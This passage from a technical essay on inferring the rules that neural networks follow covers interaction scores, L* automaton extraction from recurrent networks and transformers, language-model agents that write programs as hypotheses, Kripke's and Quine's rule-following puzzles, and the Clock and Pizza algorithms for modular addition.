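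The score was 1.4 when the words were absent. The network hasn't changed, but the score now measures the difference between "not" and "very" as well as the effect of "not".

Researchers often look for a replacement that carries no information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zeros and average values because they can make the input unnatural. It uses a mask token instead, and argues that this removes a word's meaning without this problem.

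That is plausible for models like BERT, which learn by filling in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for diffusion language models, which also learn to fill in masks. But it points out that models trained to predict the next token, including most current chatbots, never learn to treat any token as missing information. For these models, a mask or padding token may be just another unfamiliar input.

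Using real words avoids strange tokens but raises another problem. Replacements chosen without regard to the rest of the sentence can produce nonsense, on which the network may behave oddly, while replacements chosen to fit the sentence may restore the meaning that the investigator wanted to remove. In "The film wasn't bad, and I loved it", a word that fits in place of "bad" is quite likely to be "terrible" or "boring", so the output would barely change and "bad" would seem unimportant. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, notes that the two kinds of replacement are suited to different questions, and that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

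When the aim is to find a compositional rule, the bracket experiment suggests using replacements for which the candidate rules make clear predictions. Replacing "not" with "very" and "bad" with "good" meets this condition, because every version is ordinary English. An interaction that keeps its sign under several reasonable replacements is much better evidence than an interaction that appears with only one replacement.

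### From scores to a rule

Even a reliable interaction score doesn't identify the rule behind it, because different rules can produce the same score. Take two inputs that can each be 0 or 1. An OR rule outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND rule outputs 1 only if both are. Suppose the investigator replaces each input with 0 or 1 at random. The average interaction is −0.25 both for the OR rule tested where both inputs are 1 and for the AND rule tested where only one input is 1. Under the OR rule, each input can substitute for the other, whereas under the AND rule, the input that is 0 stops the other from having any effect.

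Oh proposes looking at a part's effect both by itself and in context, instead of only at the difference between the two. By itself, "bad" lowers the score by 0.8. After "not", it raises the score from −0.2 to 0.4. Oh would call this effect "reversed". Other labels include "amplified", "redundant" (for substitution) and "gated" (when another part switches the effect off). In tests with known functions, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating, while these labels were right about 75% of the time. Oh's experiments used tables of data, such as medical insurance records, so it is unknown how well the labels work for text.

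A strong interaction doesn't show that a rule exists, either. Singhvi and colleagues found that words within fixed expressions such as "break a leg" often interact more strongly than other words, and took this as a sign that the models process these phrases less compositionally. But "not bad" also has a strong interaction, even though its meaning follows from a rule. A network that had memorised "not bad" as a unit could produce the same +1.4 as one that reversed the score of "bad".

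To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to compare scores across many words. With the shift for "not" now set at 1.4 points, the flipping rule predicts an interaction of −1.4 for "good" and the shifting rule predicts −1.2, so a little noise could hide the difference. For "decent", a milder word that scores 0.3, the flipping rule predicts −0.4 and the shifting rule still predicts −1.2. If the network has only memorised a phrase such as "not good", that implies nothing about "not decent". An interaction that varies with the strength of the word favours the flipping rule, while one that stays the same for all favourable words favours the shifting rule. The investigator still has to think of both rules before using the scores to choose between them.

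## Recovering a whole rule through queries and counterexamples

A learning algorithm can build a rule from the network's outputs without a prewritten list of candidates. It proposes a rule that gives an output for every possible input, then searches for a counterexample, an input on which the network's output differs from the rule's. It revises the rule after each counterexample and stops when the search finds no more.

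Researchers understand this process best for rules that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. It accepts the input if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

Suppose the rule reverses a phrase's label once for every "not", and every phrase consists of some "not"s and "very"s followed by "good". A phrase is then positive if the number of "not"s is even. An automaton for this rule needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", which is the accepting state. Each "not" moves it to the other state, and each "very" leaves it where it is. Because it tracks only whether the number of "not"s is even or odd, it works for phrases of any length.

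The learning algorithm can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, it requests the network's output on one chosen input. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule and receives either confirmation that the rule matches the network on every input or a counterexample, which is an input on which they disagree. Angluin (1987) proved in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* that an algorithm called L* can learn any finite automaton exactly from these two kinds of query.

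### L* on the "not" rule

L* records the network's labels in an observation table. Each row represents the beginning of an input, each column represents an ending, and each cell holds the network's label for the two joined together. If two beginnings have identical rows, L* treats them as leading to the same state, because no ending tried so far has produced different labels for them.

Some rows hold beginnings that represent states. The others extend those beginnings by one word to show which state each word leads to. L* starts with an empty beginning and an empty ending. For the "not" rule, the label is + for the empty beginning, − for "not" and + for "very" (leaving out the final "good" each time).

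L* then checks whether the table is closed, meaning that every extension has the same row as some state. The table isn't closed, because "not" has a − and the only state so far has a +. L* therefore makes "not" a state and queries its two extensions.

| Beginning | Role | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | state | + |
| not | state | − |
| very | extension | + |
| not not | extension | + |
| not very | extension | − |

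The table is now closed. It must also be consistent, which means that if two states have identical rows, adding the same word to both must give identical rows. The two states here have different rows, so the table is consistent, and L* can build an automaton from it. "Very" has the same row as the empty beginning, so "very" leaves the first state unchanged. "Not not" also has that row, so a second "not" leads back to the first state. This is the two-state automaton for even numbers of "not"s, and it took five membership queries. L* submits it as an equivalence query, and the answer is "yes".

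But a network that reverses the label only when there is exactly one "not" would give those same five labels, so L* would propose the same automaton. The equivalence query would then return a counterexample such as "not not not", which the automaton rejects and the network accepts.

In the standard version, described in the course notes *Learning Automata* (2024), L* adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the states. The table is then no longer consistent, because the empty beginning and "not not" both have a +, but adding "not" gives − after the first and + after the second. The two beginnings can't be the same state, so L* adds "not" as a second ending.

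| State | Label alone | Label with "not" added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | + | − |
| not | − | + |
| not not | + | + |
| not not not | + | + |

There are now three different rows, and the new automaton has three states: no "not", one "not", and two or more. The next equivalence query gets a "yes".

Every counterexample adds at least one new state, so L* needs at most *n* equivalence queries to learn a rule with *n* states. It also returns the smallest automaton with the right behaviour. The network may compute the same outputs differently, since many different rules can give the same output for every input.

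Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to find a rule. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of query, including one where the answer to a wrong proposal is just "no". Suppose a network accepts only one particular sequence of 20 words, each either "not" or "very". An automaton with 22 states can express this rule. But Angluin showed that without counterexamples, any algorithm may need 2²⁰ − 1 queries (over a million) to find it, because each "no" rules out only one sequence. With counterexamples, the running time of L* grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

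Counterexamples can also speed up a search through a fixed list of candidate rules. Angluin describes a strategy of proposing a combined rule, which accepts an input if more than half of the remaining candidates do. Each counterexample eliminates at least half of the candidates, because they were wrong about that input. Nine counterexamples are enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to one, whereas proposing the candidates one at a time could take 999 queries. Like expected information gain, the strategy works by splitting the list evenly. For long lists, however, it is usually impractical to work out the majority's verdict on every input.

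### The trouble with equivalence queries

Membership queries are easy because the investigator only has to run the network and read its output labels, which requires the lowest grade of access. A network cannot answer an equivalence query directly, because it has no way to compare a whole rule with its own behaviour. An investigator could ask a language model whether a rule describes what it does, but the answer would only be another self-report.

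Testing more inputs can't fully replace the equivalence query. The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine unless its number of states has a known limit. Suppose an investigator tests every sequence of "not" and "very" up to 20 words long, about two million in all, and every label fits the even-number rule. The network might still follow that rule up to 20 words and accept every longer sequence. Such a machine needs more states, because it has to keep track of length, but the results don't rule it out.

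The problem can be solved in principle if the number of states has a known limit. If two automata with at most *n* states each disagree on any input, they disagree on one of at most 2*n* − 2 words, so the investigator can test every input up to that length. With a two-word vocabulary, that means seven inputs for two states and 524,287 for ten, and the number roughly quadruples with each further state. But nobody knows a useful limit for a large neural network.

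Angluin therefore proposed a substitute based on random sampling. Instead of making the *i*-th equivalence query, the investigator draws

$$q_i=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)$$

random inputs and compares the network's output on each with the proposed rule. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the investigator accepts the rule. Here ε is the error rate that the investigator is willing to tolerate, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a rule that is worse than that. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check takes 369 inputs and the tenth takes 993.

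To see where the formula comes from, take a rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs or more. It passes one random test with probability at most 1 − ε, and all *q*<sub>i</sub> tests with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i}\le e^{-\varepsilon q_i}=\frac{\delta}{2^i}.$$

The risks over all the checks add up to δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, which never exceeds δ. Later checks need more inputs because each one is another chance for a bad rule to pass. For a rule with ten states, which needs at most ten checks, the total is about 6,800 inputs.

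With 95% probability, then, the final rule disagrees with the network on less than 1% of inputs drawn in the same way. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs drawn in another way, and it doesn't mean the rule is exactly right. The earlier network that reverses the label only for exactly one "not" disagrees with the even-number rule on phrases with three, five or any higher odd number of "not"s. If one sampled phrase in 10,000 is like this, 369 samples will miss them all about 96% of the time. The investigator will then accept the even-number rule, and the guarantee will still hold, because that rule is wrong on only 0.01% of these phrases. If the investigator instead samples random sequences of ten words, each equally likely to be "not" or "very", 49% of them are counterexamples and one will turn up almost at once.

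### Recurrent networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applied L* to trained recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and after each symbol updates a list of numbers that carries information forward. This list resembles the state of an automaton, but it can take a vast number of values.

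Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples inside the network. They divided the possible lists of numbers into regions and treated each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They ran this automaton alongside the one L* had proposed. If the two disagreed about an input, the researchers ran the network on that input to find out which was wrong. If L*'s automaton was wrong, that input was a counterexample. If the rougher one was wrong, they divided one of its regions and continued. They accepted L*'s proposal once the two automata agreed, or stopped when time ran out.

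This method depends on reading the network's activations, so it isn't black-box. It never produces a false counterexample, because it checks every disagreement against the network. But the two automata can agree and both be wrong, so Weiss and colleagues don't claim that the accepted rule is exactly right.

On the Tomita grammars, seven small languages often used for such tests, the method recovered the correct rule from every network in under two seconds. One of these languages is close to the "not" rule, since it accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of each. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases the method recovered exactly the language used for training. In one case it stopped far too early, with a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly.

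They also compared their search through activations with random sampling, using strings of lower-case letters and round brackets. A string was correct if its brackets balanced. Two networks had each learned to classify about 44,600 training strings without error. Every automaton that L* proposed handled brackets up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After at most 400 seconds, the search through activations had produced automata that handled eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling, the automata handled only two and three levels, and agreed on 87% and 94%.

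Sampling did so badly more because it drew symbols uniformly than because it had only black-box access. The shortest string with two levels of nesting is "(())", and with 28 possible symbols, a random four-symbol string has a 1 in 614,656 chance of being that one. The sampler tried at most 1,000 strings of each length. An investigator who suspected that brackets mattered could have sampled nested brackets and found the same counterexamples without looking inside the network.

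The search through activations found some counterexamples that were harder to anticipate. One network accepted a string with unbalanced brackets. Another, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample for this network in 400 seconds.

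Weiss and colleagues never obtained a usable rule for the email network. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, which did little better than guessing on the training strings. L* treats every label as exact, so it has to build extra states to reproduce the network's odd mistakes. If a network mostly follows a simple rule, with scattered exceptions, L* can therefore produce an automaton so large that the simple rule is hard to find.

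### Transformers

Transformers don't pass a state from one symbol to the next, so *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the method to use the activations just before the output layer in place of the recurrent state. Its search for counterexamples therefore also needs access to the network's internals. The extracted Moore machines are finite automata that can give any number of different labels instead of just "accept" and "reject".

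For each of seven simple languages, they trained three small transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. The task was to report the correct automaton's state. The table gives average accuracy over the last ten positions of the test strings, where mistakes are most likely.

| Language | Network's accuracy (%) | Agreement between extracted machine and network (%) | Correct machine extracted |
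|---|---|---|---|
| Strings starting with 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Strings of 1s only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Moves along two squares | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Moves along three squares | 95.0 | 95.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, one level | 99.6 | 99.6 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, two levels | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s (parity) | 45.8 | 49.6 | 2 of 3 |

In the "squares" languages, the two symbols mean a step left or right, and a step past the end has no effect.

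The method usually recovered the correct machine when the network had learned the language. Parity, the "not" rule with its labels swapped, was the exception. Transformers can express parity in principle, but they have repeatedly failed to learn it from examples in experiments. Adriaensen and Maene's networks made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and were no better than chance by the end of the test strings.

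The method still extracted the correct parity machine from two of these three networks in a fraction of a second, probably because the search starts with short inputs, on which the networks do follow the rule, and stopped before it reached longer ones. The third extraction ran out of time. An investigator who looked only at the extracted machines would have concluded that two of the networks had learned parity. On long strings, however, these networks agreed with their machines only about half the time, which shows that they hadn't learned it. An extracted rule needs a separate test on inputs unlike those used to find it, such as longer ones.

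The method was more revealing when the training data were ambiguous. Adriaensen and Maene trained some networks only on strings that belonged to the language. For the language of 1s only, the training data contained no 0s, so nothing in it showed that a 0 should lead to rejection. These networks had 0% accuracy at the end of the test strings, but the extracted machine matched their output at 100% of those positions. It was the correct machine without its "garbage" state, which an automaton enters once nothing that follows can make the input valid. So the networks had learned a definite rule that fitted their training data, and the extraction recovered it.

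Sequence accuracy, the usual measure for character prediction, can hide this kind of mistake. In character prediction, the network has to list which symbols could come next. Sequence accuracy counts a string as accepted only if the network allowed every symbol in it and also allowed the string to end there. Suppose the language is brackets with one level of nesting, and the string is ")()". A network that has learned the language will reject the first bracket and then predict that nothing that follows can make the string valid. Another network might reject the first bracket but predict the rest as if the string were "()". That network has learned a different language, the one about moves along two squares. Its sequence accuracy can still be perfect, because one forbidden symbol is enough to reject the string and the measure disregards all later predictions. The extracted machine would show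 the difference between the two networks.

### Searching with outputs alone

An outside observer can't read activations, so they have to find counterexamples another way. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes work by Mayr and Yovine that used L* with Angluin's sampling on neural networks. This method needs only labels and has her guarantee, which the search through activations lacks, but it can miss the rare inputs that Weiss and colleagues found.

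*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses the same sampling formula for a richer kind of rule. A finite automaton can't check brackets nested to unlimited depth, because each level needs another state. A tree automaton reads a branching structure, so it can handle nesting with a fixed number of states. An earlier version of the method searched a network's activations for counterexamples. The new one draws random trees and runs the network on the corresponding strings, so it works on any system that accepts or rejects its input. Sampling trees should also make nested examples much easier to find than sampling symbols one by one. But the guarantee applies to trees drawn uniformly at random, which may look very little like those of ordinary sentences.

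Investigators could cover both realistic and unusual inputs by drawing half from ordinary text and building the other half to contain several negations, long gaps or deep nesting. If the final rule is wrong on less than 1% of the mixture, it must be wrong on less than 2% of each half.

Imitation might offer another way around the lack of access. Adriaensen and Maene mention a separate project that trained a recurrent network to copy a transformer's behaviour, then extracted an automaton from the copy. They object that the automaton describes the copy and not the transformer. An outside observer could address this by using the copy only to suggest counterexamples and testing each one on the original network. A poor copy would then waste queries but couldn't introduce false counterexamples.

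### Programs as hypotheses

Many rules are clumsy to write as automata. A rule that accepts a string if it has more *a*'s than *b*'s takes one line of code, but no finite automaton can implement it for strings of every length, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. L* would keep adding states as it received longer counterexamples.

Programs are much more flexible, and computer scientists have long searched for them in a similar way. In counterexample-guided synthesis, which dates from 2006, one component proposes a program that fits all the examples so far. Another checks the program against a specification and returns a counterexample if the program fails. The hard part is proposing good programs, because there are so many possibilities. Language models can now propose such programs and also choose the queries.

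FIND, a 2023 benchmark, was an early test of this approach. It gave language models black-box access to functions on numbers and text, including some built to resemble parts of a neural network, and had them experiment with each function and then describe it. The descriptions often captured a function's general behaviour but missed its exceptions. ORACLE, a 2025 benchmark, also hid functions inside black boxes and limited how many turns models had to explore them. OpenAI's o3 did best overall but struggled with the harder boxes, and the models tested had trouble planning which inputs to try.

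Results have since improved a great deal. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives language models tools for working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. The model writes its current theory as a program, and the tools run it on every interaction so far and report any it predicts wrongly. The model can also use the program to plan a series of actions. As the actions run, the tools compare each result with the program's prediction. At the first mismatch, they cancel the rest of the plan and return the mismatch to the model as a counterexample.

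One of the tests was DiG-bench, a set of text games from August 2026 with hidden rules and hidden conditions for winning. Players have a limited number of steps and lives, so they can't try everything. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. At medium effort, it won 19.3 games on average with Schema and 8.7 without it. At maximum effort, the averages were 20.3 and 18.0. Schema therefore helped more when the model did less reasoning of its own. Almost all the games it still lost were in the hardest of the seven tiers.

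In one game the player has to discover which strings of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* satisfy a hidden rule. Practice queries, which are membership queries, cost no lives. On the third level, the model made twelve of them:

| Rule in the program at the time | Strings accepted | Strings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none | a | – |
| ends in *a* | – | b, c, d, ab, ba |
| starts and ends in *a* | aa, aba, ac | – |
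| has more *a*'s than *b*'s | baa, cad | abba |

The rejection of "ba" refuted the first rule, and the acceptance of "ac" refuted the second. The model then switched from the positions of letters to their counts. It chose the last three strings well, since "baa" and "abba" show that the number of *b*'s matters and that the string doesn't have to start with *a*. The program now reproduced all 107 interactions it could be checked on, including those from earlier levels. The model then correctly classified all eight strings in a quiz, including seven it hadn't tried during practice.

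This is good evidence for the rule, but it doesn't exclude every alternative. A rule that requires more *a*'s than *b*'s and at least as many *a*'s as *c*'s gives the same answers for all twelve practice strings and all eight quiz strings. The string "acc" would have distinguished the two rules, but the model never tried it. The simpler rule is more likely to be right, particularly in a game that people designed. But a program that fits the whole history has passed a much weaker test than an equivalence query, because the history contains only the inputs the model tried, and a model has little reason to test *c* if none of its hypotheses involve *c*.

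Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which mattered. They tested the resulting versions with Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games with unstated rules, using the ten public games that took people the most actions. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions needed, relative to people playing for the first time.

| Version of Schema | Score (%) |
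|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No checking against past interactions | 62.3 |
| No planning tools | 59.2 |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8 |
| No checking of predictions during a plan | 52.4 |

In one game, the version that didn't check past interactions revised its program to deal with a new level. The revision made some previously correct predictions wrong, and the program's agreement with past interactions fell from 98% to 65%. In another game, the version that didn't check predictions during a plan planned as if it could use refuelling stations more than once. The first of its 43 planned actions showed that this was wrong, but the model carried out the other 42 and ran out of energy.

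These scores measure how well a model plays, so they don't isolate how well it infers rules. For example, planning can save actions even after the model has the right rule. But the two kinds of checking are directly relevant to the search for a rule, since one preserves what the model learned from earlier counterexamples and the other finds new ones quickly.

People wrote most of the hidden rules in these tests, so a short program that predicts every output exists, and it makes sense to keep revising until no mismatches remain. A trained network may have no such program. If the network reverses labels correctly for most phrases but makes scattered mistakes, an agent that keeps revising until the fit is perfect will add one special case after another, much as L* did with the email network.

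An investigator can instead keep the short program and measure how often it is wrong. Once the program is final, this only requires testing it on random inputs that weren't used to write it. If it predicts the network's output correctly on 299 such inputs, its error rate on inputs from the same distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence. If it gets 30 of the 299 wrong, it matches the network about 90% of the time, and the investigator can look for a pattern in those 30 errors before deciding whether the rule needs another clause.

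## Why the same behaviour can come from different rules

A program that correctly predicts a network's output on 299 fresh inputs is a good description of what the network does with inputs of that kind, but the network may not use the same rule. The program and the network could differ on inputs that nobody has tried, or they could agree on every input and still work differently. The network could also contain a correct rule whose result a later step overrides. Sometimes two accounts of a network seem to conflict only because one is more detailed. Each of these possibilities needs its own kind of test, and some can't be resolved by looking at outputs.

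### Untried inputs

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example of the first gap in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic replies that you should have answered 5, because in the past you used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus":

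$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions.

If a network answers 125 when given 68 + 57, it isn't computing the version of quus that matches addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 here. It could still be computing a version that departs from addition at 1,000. Testing larger numbers would rule out that version, but another could depart from addition beyond the largest number tested. This is consistent with Moore's theorem that no finite experiment can identify a machine of unknown size.

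Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about your past behaviour or thoughts made "plus" mean addition, and assumes you know all of those facts. You could reply that you would have given the sum for larger numbers if asked. Kripke objects that some numbers are too large for you to add, so quus could differ from addition for those numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists systematic errors as another difficulty. The reply seems to imply that someone who regularly forgets to carry the 1 means some odd function for which their answers are correct.

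A language model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so its behaviour can't show whether it computes addition or a function that differs from addition beyond that length. And if the model gets some sums wrong in a regular way, only a more complicated rule than addition fits all of its outputs. To call those outputs errors, an investigator needs a reason to treat addition as the rule the network is following.

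Trained networks can behave like quus. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on parity, and the transformers followed the rule on short strings but not on long ones. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but the map implied by its predictions included roads that don't exist. When the researchers forced it to make detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

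Most people would reject quus because addition is simpler. To see how much work simplicity is doing, let *D* be a set of answers that both rules predict exactly. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{plus}\mid D)}{P(\text{quus}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{plus})}{P(\text{quus})}.$$

If you start out thinking addition is 1,000 times as likely as quus, you should still think so after seeing a million sums that fit both rules. Your preference comes entirely from what you assumed beforehand, and only a sum for which the rules give different answers can change it.

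Starting with a preference for simple rules can be reasonable, particularly if similar networks have usually extended simple patterns. But training may not favour the rules that look simple to a person. Many of the networks trained on ambiguous questions learned to move the first auxiliary, while others learned to move the main one. How simple a rule is also depends on the terms used to state it. "Reverse whatever is in the scope of 'not'" is a short rule only for someone who already has the concept of scope.

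Kripke considered simplicity as an answer to the sceptic and rejected it, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses but can't establish what fact they are about. This objection matters less for untried inputs to a network, since there is a fact about what the network would output and we can check it. The objection is serious when two rules agree on every input, because then no output could show that the simpler one was right.

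### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagined Danish boys learning English at two schools, one using an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin and the other a more modern grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it.

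Two different grammars of English can allow exactly the same sentences. Quine said that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so neither grammar guides native English speakers. Chomsky and his followers held that one of them guides native speakers unconsciously, and that a linguist who describes the other has the grammar wrong. Quine allowed that this might be true but asked what would count as evidence for it. Judgments about which sentences are acceptable can't help, because both grammars predict the same judgments.

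Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Quine argued that asking speakers which division is correct doesn't help, because we don't yet know what the question means. A better test would use other behaviour, such as which transformations or inferences speakers accept. The fieldworker's test of moving "the book fell" to the front of a sentence is an example. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies later looked for evidence in how people learn and lose parts of a language.

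A network can't be guided in Quine's strict sense, unless we count a language model's unreliable reports of its own rule. But Quine also described guidance as cause and effect, and that idea applies to networks. In this sense, a rule guides a network if the rule's steps correspond to steps inside the network that cause its output.

The extreme case is a lookup table, which lists an answer for each input. If there are finitely many possible inputs, some table fits the network's behaviour as well as any rule could. Quine quoted the linguist Paul Postal's remark that saying a language has rules only means that its speakers haven't learned each sentence separately. Everyone therefore agrees that people can't be relying on a complete table.

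We can often rule out a lookup table by counting. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ sequences of ten words, far more than any network could store one by one. If a network handles randomly chosen sequences correctly, it can't be looking them all up. This argument doesn't rule out a mixture of stored phrases and rules, which evidence on word formation suggests some models use. It also fails for small tasks. Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 58 involves only 3,481 ordered pairs, and a modest network could store them all.

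For small tasks, the investigator can hold some inputs out of training and test the network on them. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, and the networks they studied also got the remaining 700 or so right. A table copied from the training data would have had no entries for those pairs, so the networks must have had some method of adding, but the correct answers don't show which one.

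### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers have worked out two such methods in detail. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, where you subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Two of their networks represented the numbers 0 to 58 as points on circles. On each circle, the number *a* sits at the angle *w*<sub>k</sub>*a*, where

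$$w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{59},$$

and its coordinates are cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*) and sin(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*). The whole number *k* sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. Each network used several circles with different values of *k* and added up the results.

One network followed a procedure that earlier researchers had found, now known as the Clock. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

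$$\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)=\cos(w_k(a+b)).$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then compares the combined angle with the angle of each possible answer *c*, which produces the logit

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(a,b,c)=\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

The other network followed a procedure that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. It averages the coordinates of the two points instead of multiplying them, which gives their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. Each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices around its line, hence the name.

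Some midpoints lie on one side of the centre and some on the other, so the network has to treat the two directions along a line as the same. It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle, using the fact that

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t.$$

The result is the logit

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(a,b,c)=\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and close to 0 when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

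An ordinary 12-hour clock with one circle shows the difference. The correct answer to all four sums below is 6 o'clock.

| Sum | Midpoint | Clock logit for 6 | Pizza logit for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4 | towards 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 10 | towards 9 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | towards 3, nearer the centre | 1 | 0.50 |
| 12 + 6 | exactly at the centre | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza procedure can't solve 12 + 6 with this circle, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, so the extra factor is always above zero. Multiplying all the logits for a sum by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. The two formulas therefore give the same answer for all 3,481 pairs, and an observer who sees only the answers can't tell them apart.

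An observer who sees logits can. In the Pizza formula, the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, and in the Clock formula it doesn't. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a number they call distance irrelevance. Let *L*<sub>i,j</sub> be the network's logit for the correct answer to *i* + *j*. Then

$$q=\frac{\frac{1}{59}\sum_{d=0}^{58}\operatorname{std}_i(L_{i,i+d})}{\operatorname{std}_{i,j}(L_{i,j})}.$$

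The numerator measures how much the logits vary among pairs with the same difference *d*, and the denominator measures how much they vary overall. If *d* completely determines the logit, *q* is 0. If *d* has no effect on the logit, *q* is close to 1. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85, although both added correctly.

Whether two rules agree on every input depends on what counts as the output. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answer for every input, but not the same logits. If two candidate rules give the same answers, an investigator should check whether they also predict the same logits before concluding that behaviour can't distinguish them.

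A good fit to the logits can be misleading. Yip and colleagues studied a network with the Pizza design and found that the Clock formula fitted its full set of logits better, explaining 98% of the variation against 86% for the Pizza formula. This happened because a second, weaker signal in the same units raised the correct logit for numbers on opposite sides of the circle and lowered it for numbers close together, which partly cancelled the Pizza's distinctive pattern. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the computation that doubles the angle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 85%. Isolating that part required access to the weights, so someone who had only compared the two formulas with the logits would have picked the wrong procedure.

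Zhong and colleagues also used a test that requires access to the network's internals. It measures how similarly small changes to the representations of *a* and *b* affect the logits. The effects should be the same under the Pizza procedure, which only averages the two representations, but generally not under the Clock procedure. The similarity was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network.

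The procedure a network learned depended on its design. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention makes possible. The Pizza mainly requires absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU units (these pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero). When Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced the role of attention, the learned procedure switched fairly sharply from the Clock to the Pizza. Some networks may use both, with some circles following the Clock and others the Pizza.

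Many networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly represented the numbers as clean circles, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. A test designed to choose between the Clock and the Pizza could misclassify any network that used neither. As with the rules for "not", separating two candidates doesn't show that either is correct.

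### One algorithm or two?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

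This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate clues. A unit tied to one circle responds to numbers that are close together on that circle, so its activity suggests that the answer is in that group. On another circle, the numbers are arranged differently, so a unit tied to it points to a different group. With enough circles, the correct answer is the only number that fits all the clues. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

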